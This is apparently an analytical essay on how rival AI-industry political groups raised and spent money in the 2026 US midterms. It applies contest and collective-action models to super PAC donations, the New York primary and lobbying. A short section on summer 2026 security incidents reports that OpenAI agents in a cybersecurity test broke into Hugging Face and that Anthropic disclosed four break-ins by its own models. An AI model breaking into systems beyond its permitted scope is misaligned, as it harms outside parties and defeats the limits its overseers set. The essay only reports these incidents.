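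Rivals also face the same government agenda. Baumgartner and colleagues (2011) found that lobbying of Congress follows what Congress is working on, and that presidential activity has no additional effect in areas where Congress dominates. Lobbying budgets can also rise without a common event or an opponent. Moshary and Slattery (2024), in *Consolidation and Political Influence in the Auto Retail Industry*, estimate that mergers between car dealers raised the industry's lobbying by about 70%, because a larger dealer keeps more of the benefit of a favourable law.

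In *Informational Lobbying and Counter-lobbying over Budgets*, Cameron and de Figueiredo model how much competing groups should spend to inform state legislators. The amount depends on which party controls the proposal and the veto, how far the legislature leans to one side, and whether the state writes its budget every year or every two years. They found the predicted patterns in the spending of 590 firms and unions in 12 states. These results support the model as a whole, but they don't isolate what one group spent in response to another's spending, because party control and the budget calendar affect both sides at once.

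### Spending that stays

Companies that start lobbying also tend to continue, which can make a brief response to a rival look like a long contest. In *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying*, Kerr, Lincoln and Mishra (2014) studied US companies from 1998 to 2006. Few lobbied, and those that did were mostly large. In an earlier version, they attribute the persistence to barriers to entry, meaning the costs of getting started.

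Suppose opening a Washington office costs $1 million, and lobbying then brings in $200,000 a year more than it costs. A company that looks two years ahead will not open an office. If a hostile bill raises the yearly gain to $2 million, the company will open one. When the bill dies, the gain drops back to $200,000, but the company has already paid for the office and has no reason to close it. If two rivals both do this, their budgets rise together and stay high, although neither is reacting to the other any more.

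The H-1B episode is consistent with this. Kerr and colleagues found that the companies that took up immigration were mostly already lobbying on other issues. Among companies already lobbying, the response depended on how much immigration mattered to their business, not on how much they had lobbied before. A company may therefore respond to a rival by having its existing lobbyists switch issues, with little change in its total spending, the only spending figure that lobbying reports give.

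Some responses to a rival's political spending leave no public record, such as threats to spend that are never carried out and gifts to nonprofits that keep their donors secret. *The Political Power of Firms* (Bombardini and Trebbi, 2025) reproduces an "Influence Wheel" from the files of the tobacco company Philip Morris, which shows the many channels a company can use, from federal lobbying to grassroots campaigns. Hidden responses make matching look rarer than it is, while events that affect rivals at the same time make it look more frequent, and nobody knows which error is larger.

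### Fairshake and the California betting measures

In the 2024 elections, the crypto super PAC Fairshake and its affiliates spent more than $130 million on races for Congress, and no opponent of the industry built a super PAC close to that size. Most of Fairshake's money came from Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter, a critic of the industry who was running for the Senate in California, and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown, the Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Porter came third in the primary and Brown lost in November.

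Consumer groups and some senators opposed the industry's bills, but the people who might lose from lax crypto rules were scattered, and few knew they were at risk. Fairshake's advertisements also avoided the subject. Those against Porter attacked her record and character, so they gave voters who distrusted the industry nothing to react to. Democratic groups spent heavily to defend Brown, but control of the Senate was at stake, and they would have defended his seat even without Fairshake's involvement.

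Both sides spent heavily in California's 2022 fight over sports betting. Native American tribes sponsored Proposition 26, which would have allowed in-person betting at tribal casinos and racetracks. FanDuel, DraftKings and other betting companies sponsored Proposition 27, which would have allowed online betting across the state. The campaigns raised about $460 million, roughly twice the previous U.S. record for a ballot fight, the $224 million raised in the 2020 contest over the employment status of Uber and Lyft drivers. The online companies supplied about $170 million. Most of the rest came from tribes, and the state's card rooms paid more than $40 million to fight Proposition 26.

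Voters rejected both in November. Proposition 26 got about 33% of the vote and Proposition 27 about 18%.

This contest also began with an event that affected both sides. In 2018 the Supreme Court let states legalise sports betting, and forecasts put the California market at around $3 billion a year. But California committees register for or against a named measure, so the money that tribes raised against Proposition 27 could only have been a response to Proposition 27. Few other cases allow that inference. The tribes' response was also large, and their campaign said that defeating Proposition 27 was a higher priority than passing its own measure.

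The tribes already had the exclusive right to run casinos in California, and Proposition 27 threatened to bring national companies into the state's gambling market. By defeating it, the tribes kept their rent, while the online companies spent $170 million and got nothing. When polls in the autumn showed their measure far behind, the companies cut back their television advertising, as contest theory predicts an underdog will.

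### Conditions that went with matching

| Contest | Did someone on the other side have a large stake? | Could opponents see one decision to fight over? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| California betting, 2022 | Yes, tribes with casinos | Yes, a ballot measure | Heavy spending in reply |
| US mergers | Yes, close competitors | Yes, an antitrust review | More lobbying after the announcement |
| Supreme Court cases | Often | Yes, a named case | Briefs on both sides |
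| Japanese car dealers | Yes, the Big Three | No, donations to many members | Dealers gave less where Detroit was strong |
| Crypto, 2024 | No, losses widely spread | Hardly, since advertisements avoided the subject | No comparable opposing super PAC |

The size of an opponent's stake seems to matter most. In every contest in the table that produced a clear reply, an opponent had a great deal to lose and enough money to respond. The lack of such an opponent is the simplest explanation for Fairshake's easy year. A visible decision also helps, because opponents can see where to spend. But researchers can detect replies more easily in these cases, so this pattern calls for some caution.

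There is much less evidence about the amounts rivals spend. California is the only example here in which both sides' spending on one question is public, and there the tribes raised more than the companies did. Contest theory predicts that the side that is ahead will match its rival's spending and the side that is behind will cut back, and the last weeks of that campaign followed this pattern. One campaign cannot establish the pattern, however, and voters may have opposed online betting long before the tribes began advertising.

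## Did AI groups match each other's spending in 2025 and 2026?

The guardrails camp raised and spent money in response to the light-touch camp, most clearly in one New York primary, but the light-touch camp's donors did not do the same. They had promised most of their money before the guardrails camp's main network existed and had almost stopped giving by April 2026.

### Who gave, and when

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 and announced more than $100 million in initial funding. Anthropic had tentatively supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and had then endorsed other state bills. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, Rogelberg (2026) reports that Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks Leading the Future was a response to this support and might not exist without it. If he is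 right, its founders were responding to a rival's legislative progress, not its spending.

Public First followed in November under two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Its goal was to counter Leading the Future, according to Sledge. But it initially aimed to raise only $50 million, about half of what its rival had announced (Jenkins 2026, *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*).

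Anthropic announced its first $20 million gift to the nonprofit Public First Action on 12 February 2026. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" and pointing to the "vast resources" of groups that oppose regulation. The company's statement is direct testimony that a rival's money prompted a donation, though a company making its first large political gift has reason to present it as self-defence.

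| When | Light-touch camp | Guardrails camp |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches and announces more than $100 million | |
| November 2025 | | Public First launches with a target of $50 million |
| End of 2025 | Leading the Future has received $50.3 million | |
| January to March 2026 | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders give another $25 million | Anthropic gives $20 million |
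| April to June 2026 | About $0.5 million in new donations | Public First Action says it raised $20 million in ten days in late June |
| July to September 2026 | No new donations | Anthropic gives another $20 million |
| October 2026 | | Guardrails Alliance, a newer super PAC, reports $1.65 million in new donations |

Leading the Future had received $50.3 million by the end of 2025 and, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, $25 million more by the end of March. Its super PACs had raised $75.8 million in all by July, so they received only about half a million in new donations in the second quarter. The group's cash fell from roughly $51 million to $31.5 million over the same three months. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports $20 million in transfers to affiliates, which accounts for the drop. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading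 the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported a quarter with no donations at all, which was the group's second lean quarter in a row.

Promises made in 2025 explain most of this pattern. By the end of March 2026, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given the full $50 million expected of them, and Greg Brockman and his wife had given half of their $50 million. The light-touch camp's largest donors were therefore following a schedule they had set before Public First launched, and the only large departure from it was to give less than planned.

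Public First Action, which supports AI guardrails, said on 30 June that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, which included the New York primary on 23 June. Its organisers credited a backlash against attacks on candidates who favour regulation. None of the new money came from Anthropic, according to a source quoted in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The nonprofit does not name its donors, so outsiders cannot check whether the backlash prompted their donations. Anthropic's second gift in July took the total to about $100 million.

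Anthropic (2026) said that neither of its gifts could be used to influence any candidate's election. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) had described the first gift as help in an election fight against a super PAC that planned to spend $125 million. Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to its Democratic super PAC between April and June. But by its own figures, it had raised about $60 million from other donors by then, so it could make that transfer without using Anthropic's money.

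### The New York primary

In October 2025 Alex Bores, the assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for the Manhattan seat that Jerry Nadler was giving up. The district is so Democratic that the primary effectively decides the seat. Leading the Future attacked first. One of its early advertisements claimed that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules.

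Public First's reply started small. By its first-quarter filing, its Democratic arm, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had spent nearly $470,000 on Bores and about $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman in a separate primary. The large sums came in the spring, when the PAC received nearly $10 million from Public First Action and $3.3 million from Public First's bipartisan super PAC. These total about $13 million, the amount Jenkins reports that Jobs and Democracy PAC spent on Bores.

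Published totals for the race run from about $21 million to $29 million because they include different groups.

| Spender | Side | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future network | Against Bores | $8.1 million |
| Public First network | For Bores | $13 million to $15 million |
| You Can Push Back, funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen | For Bores | $3.3 million |
| Guardrails Alliance | For Bores | $0.3 million |

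Sledge's total of $21.3 million and WYSU's of $23 million both cover the two big networks, but Sledge's puts Public First at about $13 million and WYSU's at about $15 million. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) also gives about $15 million. The $2 million difference may come from later filings or from another Public First committee. Adding Larsen's group and Guardrails Alliance to the higher total gives $26.7 million, which Rogelberg rounds to $27 million. WYSU's other total, $29 million, includes technology groups more broadly. Rogelberg's headline attributes the $27 million to a fight between Anthropic and OpenAI, but Larsen has no stated tie to either company, and Brockman gave to Leading the Future as an individual.

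Micah Lasher, another assemblyman, won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind. Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, but Leading the Future had not targeted him. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Bores said that Leading the Future's donors had tried to make an example of him and failed to frighten anyone.

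Bores may have owed much of his support to the attacks. He was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, according to Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws. Calvin has an interest in that account, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, which quotes him, gives no poll numbers. But if his account is even partly right, the race violates a basic assumption of contest models such as Tullock's, that spending more never lowers the spender's own chance of winning.

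The amounts are also hard to explain as bids for one House seat. At r = 1, a player's spending is a best response when total spending squared equals its stake times its rival's spending. If Public First spent $15 million and Leading the Future $8.1 million, the seat must have been worth about $66 million (23.1² / 8.1) to Public First and about $36 million to Leading the Future. Molly White told WYSU that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI regulation, and that the winning side would use the result to threaten other candidates. Kovacevich similarly described the spending as a signal to politicians. A signal to hundreds of politicians could be worth tens of millions of dollars to either camp.

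Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York and Lasher's former boss, also gave $10 million in support of Lasher. Counting his money with Leading the Future's, the groups opposing Bores spent about $18.1 million, and the groups supporting him spent about $18.6 million. At near-equal spending, the model predicts almost no matching. But the two sides could have reached similar totals without copying each other, since Bloomberg had reasons unrelated to AI to back a former aide.

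### The retreat and the November results

Kovacevich said after the primary that it was hard to foresee another battle like it, and he was right. According to an analysis that Sataua cites, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general-election races by 26 October, and its network had $34 million in cash. Hashim and Irwin, using the latest disclosures, put the cash at just over $20 million. Most of the group's spending that autumn went to races that were not close. It even spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsors a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

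Public First pulled back too. In July it announced $15 million to help a dozen Republicans in Congress, but its network's spending on candidates rose only from about $21 million to about $27 million between July and 11 November. Leading the Future's rose from about $25 million to $36 million over the same period. These increases are approximate because the totals come from two trackers with slightly different methods.

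| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) from groups linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana, 1st district | $0.6 million for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future | Flint lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $0.5 million for Laurie Buckhout (R) in her primary from Leading the Future, then $0.6 million against her from Guardrails Alliance | Buckhout lost |
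| Florida, 25th district | $0.3 million for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future, $0.9 million for Scott Singer (R) from Public First | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Colorado, 8th district | $0.6 million against Gabe Evans (R) from Public First | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $1 million for Rhett Marques (R) in his primary from Public First | Marques lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $0.3 million for Pete Ricketts (R), mainly in his primary, from Public First | Ricketts won against an independent |

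The results in the table come from Sataua and White. Democrats ran in six of these seven races and won all six. The Republicans lost whether Leading the Future or Public First had backed them, so the swing toward Democrats explains the results better than either camp's money does. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group outside both networks, backed Republicans for the Senate in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

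Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan reports, although its own candidates had done no better in the close races. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, and Public First had won every race it entered except Bores's, according to the CNBC text on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Neither record is strong evidence of influence, since both networks usually chose candidates who were likely to win anyway. White (*How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, 2026) found that crypto and AI groups together won every race that their candidate would have won without their help.

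After the New York primary, Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of Leading the Future, said the group would keep backing candidates who want a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". That is closer to its opponents' language than its first advertisements were. On 5 October, after the primaries but before the general election, Charles (2026) reported in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* that Sam Altman had said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

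### Lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic

Lobbying kept growing while election spending shrank. The early 2025 figures below are calculated from growth rates reported by WYSU, and the figures for the rest of the year from the companies' annual totals.

| Federal lobbying, $ million per quarter | First quarter of 2025 | Average for the rest of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
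| Anthropic | under 0.4 | about 0.9 | 1.56 | 1.97 |
| OpenAI | over 0.5 | about 0.8 | 1.02 | 1.2 |

Anthropic spent less on lobbying than OpenAI at the start of 2025 and much more a year later. The table cannot show that either company was responding to the other. Lobbying reports become public about three weeks after a quarter ends, so a company could respond to its rival's reported figure no earlier than the next quarter, and the table has too few quarters to detect such a delay.

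Both companies also shared some reasons to hire lobbyists. They were growing fast and planning to sell shares to the public, and Congress was considering bills that would bind them both. Anthropic had another reason, its open conflict with the Trump administration during the same period. The reports do not show which side a company took, so the two may have spent some of the money arguing for the same position.

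### Do the dates fit the matching models?

The best evidence of matching is how unevenly Public First spread its money. It spent $15 million supporting Bores, which was more than half of its candidate spending in 2025 and 2026 and about nine times what it had spent on Foushee by April. According to Kovacevich, New York was the only race both camps had contested by the end of June. If Public First had only been reacting to national news about AI, it would have had little reason to put so much into the one district where its rival was on the attack.

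That choice has another possible explanation. Bores had co-written one of the country's strictest AI safety laws, so he was the obvious candidate for a safety group to support, whether or not Leading the Future attacked him. The small sum spent by April doesn't show which explanation is right, because campaigns buy most of their advertising in the last weeks. A fair test would compare Bores with someone else who wrote a prominent safety law and ran in an equally expensive city, but whom Leading the Future ignored.

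Public First's behaviour also departs from the models in one respect. Forecasters expected Lasher to win, and under the models an underdog that cared only about winning the seat should have spent less as the attacks grew. Public First may have thought Bores had a better chance than the polls suggested, or it may have wanted to show other politicians that a candidate who came under attack would get help.

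Leading the Future's behaviour is closer to the prediction. It stopped at about $8 million although it had more than $30 million in the bank. In the model, at the amounts the two networks spent, Leading the Future cuts its budget by about 23 cents for each extra dollar Public First spends. But its managers would also have stopped if they thought their advertisements were making Bores famous.

Fundraising fits a matching pattern less well. Donors who match a rival's donations should give less when those donations stop. Donations to Leading the Future nearly stopped after March, yet its opponents raised $20 million in June and another $20 million from Anthropic in July. Their donors could still have been reacting to what Leading the Future had spent in New York, or to the $31.5 million its filings showed it had left. Either would still be a form of matching, but not the simplest one, in which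 new donations to one side prompt new donations to the other.

Elsewhere, the two sides rarely spent against each other in the same race. Guardrails Alliance, which two Democratic operatives founded in June to counter Leading the Future, spent $1.2 million against candidates its rival supported, mostly in token amounts. In the Democratic primary for Massachusetts's 6th district, it spent $35,000 against Dan Koh, whom Leading the Future had backed with more than $700,000. Koh led by 15 to 20 points, according to White. In Florida's governor's race, both networks helped Byron Donalds, though a chart of spending by state would make them look like rivals matching each other's spending. Leading the Future pledged $5 million for him, and Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption.

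### Security incidents and public opinion

A run of AI security incidents in the summer of 2026 might have influenced both camps at once. In July, according to the independent evaluator METR, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic later disclosed four break-ins by its own models. Hashim and Irwin think these incidents and the backlash left Leading the Future defending positions that had become untenable, such as overriding state laws without replacing them with a federal standard.

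The incidents came too late to explain the main events. By July the New York primary was over, Public First Action had raised its $80 million, and Leading the Future's donors had given very little for three months. The incidents may have helped bring in money for the guardrails camp in the autumn, when Guardrails Alliance reported new donations and Tomorrow Together, another new safety PAC, announced $4 million in spending. They may also have discouraged late gifts to Leading the Future.

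The cut in H-1B visas gave rivals the same reason to lobby. An AI break-in instead gives donors to one camp a reason to pay more and donors to the other a reason to hold back, so the camps' budgets move in opposite directions. Contest models predict a similar pattern when the underdog cuts its spending, so the two explanations are difficult to tell apart after July.

Public opinion was hostile to AI well before the incidents. In an NBC News poll in March, 57% of voters said the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. But few cared enough to vote on it. When Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked more than 6,000 people to rank 39 issues, AI came 29th, even though its importance had risen more than any other issue's. By November, anger over data centres had made AI much more prominent, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits the backlash with shaping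 key races.

Public opinion is the most convincing explanation for Leading the Future's retreat to safe seats. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes corporate money in politics, told Sledge that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". In a close race, an advertisement paid for by an AI group could give the other candidate a slogan, such as "Data Center Darline" in South Carolina. In a safe seat, the same money buys goodwill at little risk. Public opinion does less to explain Public First's retreat, unless its managers thought voters' views already made its spending unnecessary.

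### Brockman's second $25 million

Leading the Future had said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give $25 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026. In February it told The New York Times that the second $25 million would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. In June he told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he had "no plans to donate more at this time" and felt terrible that the group had become such a distraction for them. Ten days before that message, OpenAI had published a post saying that no outside political group spoke for the company. The message became public only on 30 September.

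Staff had criticised the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. In July some of them said they would pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance, which then claimed that pressure from inside and outside the company had changed Brockman's mind. Guardrails Alliance had an interest in claiming this. Brockman's own message is better evidence, though he was writing to angry colleagues and may well have emphasised their feelings over his doubts about the tactics of the group he had pledged to fund. The money was already late by the end of March, so either the pressure began earlier than the June message suggests or Brockman was hesitating for another reason.

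Hashim and Irwin cite Jay Carney, an employee of Ron Conway, as saying that Conway, another donor, also came to regret his gift. They attribute donors' unhappiness partly to the group courting both parties and then making partisan moves, which alienated Democrats like Conway.

Employees also helped the guardrails side by giving money. Between April and June, people who worked at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million to Public First's bipartisan super PAC, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. In April Anthropic set up a separate committee, AnthroPAC, which can give directly to candidates from employees' voluntary contributions of up to $5,000 a year (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates*, 2026). These sums are small compared with the $25 million that Leading the Future lost when Brockman changed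 his mind.

Brockman's withdrawal is the only large change in the light-touch camp's funding that the record ties to a cause, and neither matching nor the summer's incidents can explain it. The lack of donations from July to September is much harder to explain because it has several possible causes. Matching models predict it if the light-touch camp had fallen behind. The incidents would also have discouraged donors, OpenAI's staff had made giving embarrassing, and Leading the Future may have had more money than it could usefully spend. Its year-end filing, due on 31 January 2027, should show whether its backers have started giving again. Any new pledge would be their first made knowing how much the other camp could raise.

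## Who pays when every company in a camp gains from the win?

If Congress overrides state AI laws, every developer that wanted this gains, including those that paid nothing for the campaign. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a member of a group pays the full cost of its own contribution but gets only part of the benefit, so it would rather free-ride on the others. He concluded that large groups often fail to act on interests their members share, and that when a group does act, the members with the most to gain pay for the others. He thought groups could get round this by offering contributors something that others do not get, such as cheap insurance from a trade association.

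### One company pays for the camp

Kyung Hwan Baik worked out the contest version in 1993 and extended it in 2008. Suppose three taxi firms want the town to keep a rule that shuts out a ride-hailing company. The rule is worth 400 to the big firm, 300 to the middle firm and 100 to the small one, and its repeal is worth 400 to the ride-hailing company. The contest works like a raffle (r = 1), and each firm decides alone what to spend. If the three firms together spend X and the ride-hailing company spends Y, another dollar raises a firm's expected winnings, as in a two-player contest, by

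V × Y / (X + Y)²

The firms differ only in V, the value of the win to each. When each side spends 100, another dollar brings the big firm an expected $1.00, the middle firm 75 cents and the small firm 25 cents. The big firm therefore pays the whole 100 and the other two pay nothing, so the camp spends as if the win were worth 400 to it instead of 800.

| | Each firm decides alone | The three firms act as one |
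|---|---|---|
| Camp spends | 100 | 178 |
| Ride-hailing company spends | 100 | 89 |
| Camp's chance of winning | 50% | 67% |
| Camp's expected profit | 300 | 356 |

When each firm chooses its own spending, the middle firm does best, with an expected profit of 150. The big firm expects 100 after paying for the camp's spending. If the middle firm volunteered 50, the big firm would cut its own spending to 50, and the camp would be no more likely to win.

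The firms could agree to match each other's contributions. If the big and middle firms split every dollar equally and spend the total that is best for the middle firm, the camp spends 144 and wins 60% of the time. The big firm's expected profit rises to 168, but the middle firm's falls to 108, so the middle firm will agree only if it believes that the big firm would otherwise refuse to pay. A deal is easier between firms with equal stakes. Two firms with stakes of 400 each, which would otherwise share the cost of 100, both gain from matching.

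Free-riding makes the small sums in AI politics less puzzling. Suppose preemption is worth $10 billion to the whole industry, but no company would get more than 2% of that, or $200 million. The camp then spends as if its stake were only $200 million. Against an opponent with the same stake, it would spend $50 million, which is roughly what each camp spent. This doesn't require an unusually low r. But Google, Microsoft and Nvidia could each expect much more than 2%, so one of them should have been paying.

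### When several members pay

Baik's result assumes that each extra unit of effort costs a member the same, however much it has already bought. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray dropped this assumption in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001). If each extra unit costs a member more than the last, the big firm stops early, and a firm that has done little can supply the next unit more cheaply. Suppose an effort of e costs every member e²/100, including the ride-hailing company.

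| | Stake | Effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big taxi firm | 400 | 49 | 24 |
| Middle taxi firm | 300 | 37 | 14 |
| Small taxi firm | 100 | 12 | 1.5 |
| Ride-hailing company | 400 | 70 | 49 |

Each taxi firm's effort is now in proportion to its stake. The camp wins 59% of the time and spends less than its opponent, because its three firms each buy their cheapest units of influence. The big firm has half of the camp's total stake but still pays 62% of its costs.

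Olson's claim that large groups do worse also depends on how costs rise with effort. If three firms compete with a single rival for a prize of 300, and the three would have to divide it, they win 25% of the time when each unit of effort costs the same. When cost rises with the square of effort, they win half the time. Esteban and Ray proved that when costs rise at least this fast, larger groups do at least as well as smaller ones, even if members have to divide the prize. One developer's savings from a preemption law do not reduce another's, so the prize is not divided, which favours large groups further.

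Which version applies probably depends on the channel. A super PAC can spend one donor's dollar the same way as another's, so costs are close to constant and one or two donors should dominate. The law caps direct gifts to candidates, so no single donor can supply them all. Lobbying probably lies in between, because each company has its own contacts and technical knowledge to offer.

Members of a camp may also not know who else will pay. *Entry and disclosure in group contests* (Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin, 2026) models groups in which only the largest contribution counts, as when an official remembers only the best argument. If members can see who has joined their own group but not the others, total spending rises, because the strongest member learns that nobody else in the group will make the contribution that counts. A nonprofit that tells its donors about one another but hides them from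 outsiders might have the same effect. In the model, though, people who stay out of a group get nothing when it wins, whereas a company that gives nothing still benefits from preemption.

### Rents a company keeps and rents it shares

Companies also lobby for benefits that they alone will receive. *Allocating Lobbying Resources between Private and Collective Rents*, by Kenneth Godwin and two co-authors, models how a firm divides its budget between the two kinds of rent and tests the model on the lobbying decisions of 62 firms. Unlike earlier models, its model predicts that competition typically reduces spending.

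A firm that divides its money well gets the same return from the last dollar in each use it funds. The middle taxi firm would get back only 75 cents for a dollar spent on the shared rule, so it spends nothing on the rule, even though the prize it would share is 300. If it also competes with one equal rival for an airport contract worth 100, which it would keep for itself, its best choice is to spend 25 on the contract.

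Nvidia's recent record fits this. Permission to sell its chips in China is largely a private rent, and the company's lobbying jumped in the year it won that permission. Trackers of election money do not list Nvidia among the main donors to Leading the Future.

Meta is harder to place because it funded its own election committees instead of joining Leading the Future. In September 2025 it launched the American Technology Excellence Project to support state candidates from both parties, and a spokesperson said the company was putting in "tens of millions" (Axios, *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, 2025). *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker that links to a pledge against AI money in politics, listed four Meta committees in June 2026. The American Technology Excellence Project had $45 million and a California committee had $20 million, but both were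 dormant. The Texas and Illinois committees had spent $1.9 million in total.

Meta had several possible reasons to act alone. It objects to state bills on technology in general as well as on AI, including rules for social networks. Few AI start-ups run social networks, so that part of the prize is closer to a private rent. With its own committees, Meta also chooses the candidates and gets the credit from those who win. And a dollar given to Leading the Future might only have replaced another donor's, while a dollar spent in a state race that nobody else had entered could make a difference.

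Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, gave Quartz a broader reason, that inconsistent state rules threaten American innovation. Other developers would also benefit from stopping such rules, so having separate committees does not end free-riding. Meta may have the most at stake in state legislatures and other donors the most at stake in Congress, in which case each contest has its own main payer. This division is incomplete, since Leading the Future's nonprofit arm also ran issue advertisements for 16 state legislators in eight states, including Texas. Meta's idle $65 million suggests that the company was either holding it in reserve or had found few state races worth the money.

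### A member that loses when its own side wins

Some members of a group may be worse off if the group wins. Baik and Lee (2025), in *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, begin with regions that compete to host an airport, which would bring jobs to some residents and noise to others. Residents can spend money to help their region's bid or to sabotage it. A region's effective effort is

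X − θY

where X is the spending that helps, Y is the spending on sabotage, and θ is the amount of help that one dollar of sabotage cancels.

Nobody both supports and sabotages, and both groups free-ride. In any equilibrium with fixed amounts, only one person pays in each region, either the one with the most to gain or the one with the most to lose.

In the example of the taxi firms and the ride-hailing company, each side spends 100 and θ = 1. Suppose a fourth taxi firm would lose 150 if its own camp won. Partial sabotage is never its best choice, because each dollar lowers the camp's chance of winning by more than the one before. The firm therefore either does nothing or pays 100 to cancel the camp's effort completely. Its expected loss is 75, so it does nothing. If it would lose 250 instead, its expected loss would be 125, and it would pay the 100. The firm sabotages its camp when its loss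 from a win exceeds the total that both sides spend, here 200.

That is only the fourth firm's best response, and the big firm would react to it. Sabotage lasts in equilibrium only if both groups contain someone with enough to lose, as when two towns each fight to keep an airport out. Between the two cases, there is no equilibrium with fixed spending amounts.

Anthropic, which wants stricter rules than much of its industry, does not fit this model well because it funds the opposing camp rather than undermining the light-touch camp from inside. An earlier model by Baik (2023), which Baik and Lee contrast with their own, lets a member add its effort directly to the rival group's. A company that does this is in effect a member of the rival group, so the single-payer rule applies to it there, and with constant costs it pays only if it has the highest stake in that group. The taxi firm with 150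 to lose would get back only 38 cents from each dollar it gave to the ride-hailing company's campaign, so it would leave the ride-hailing company to pay.

Sabotage from inside looks more like the case at OpenAI, where staff pressed Greg Brockman to stop funding Leading the Future before he abandoned his second $25 million gift. If their pressure caused his decision, they removed far more money than they could have raised, which corresponds to a very high θ.

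### Who gave in the light-touch camp

Leading the Future's donor list comes close to the single-payer prediction. By the end of March 2026, Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and the two Brockmans had given about 99% of the $75.5 million raised by its main super PAC, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz, partners in one investment firm, had given two-thirds. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* counts $80.8 million for the whole network, 93% of it from the same four people.

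An investor can have a larger stake than any of the companies it backs. Suppose Andreessen Horowitz owned 20% of each of thirty start-ups, and preemption were worth $10 million to each start-up. The firm's stake would be $60 million, six times that of any one start-up, and all thirty could free-ride on its spending. State rules may also hurt start-ups more than large companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers over more sales.

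The largest companies are the main problem for the theory. Less than $1 million of the main super PAC's money came from donors other than the four, so Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia cannot have given it a large sum. Neither can Sequoia, which the Campaign Legal Center names alongside Andreessen Horowitz as a major AI investor. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counted $60 million in federal contributions from large technology and AI companies through March, of which $50 million went to Leading the Future and $10 million to all other committees.

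These companies may have stayed out because preemption is worth less to them than it seems. A company with thousands of lawyers and engineers can comply with many state laws, and might even benefit if smaller rivals cannot. Public giving is also riskier for these companies than for an investment partnership, because it could offend their customers and employees. Either explanation would fit the model, but each depends on something outsiders cannot measure, either a company's true stake or the true risk of giving.

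Small gifts do not fit either. Ron Conway gave $500,000 and the AI company Perplexity gave $100,000, which hardly mattered beside $75 million. These gifts look more like the price of good relations with larger donors or future members of Congress, the kind of private reward Olson had in mind.

The four main donors gave in equal instalments of $12.5 million. Donors choosing their best responses separately would be unlikely to give such even amounts, so they probably agreed on how to share the cost. In Baik's model, when one donor stops paying, the donor with the highest stake makes up the difference. Andreessen and Horowitz did not replace Brockman's missing $25 million, but the group finished the election with money left over, so they may have seen no need to.

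All of these shares leave out the nonprofit arm. Leading the Future told NOTUS that it and its affiliates had entered 2026 with $70 million in cash, while the super PACs' filings showed $49.6 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The nonprofit probably held the difference of about $20 million. Its donors are secret, so a large company could have given there quietly.

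### Who gave in the guardrails camp

| Pool of money | Largest known source | Its share |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future's main super PAC, to March 2026 | Andreessen and Horowitz | 66% |
| Public First Action, to June 2026 | Anthropic | 25% |
| Public First Action, after Anthropic's second gift in July | Anthropic | about 40% |

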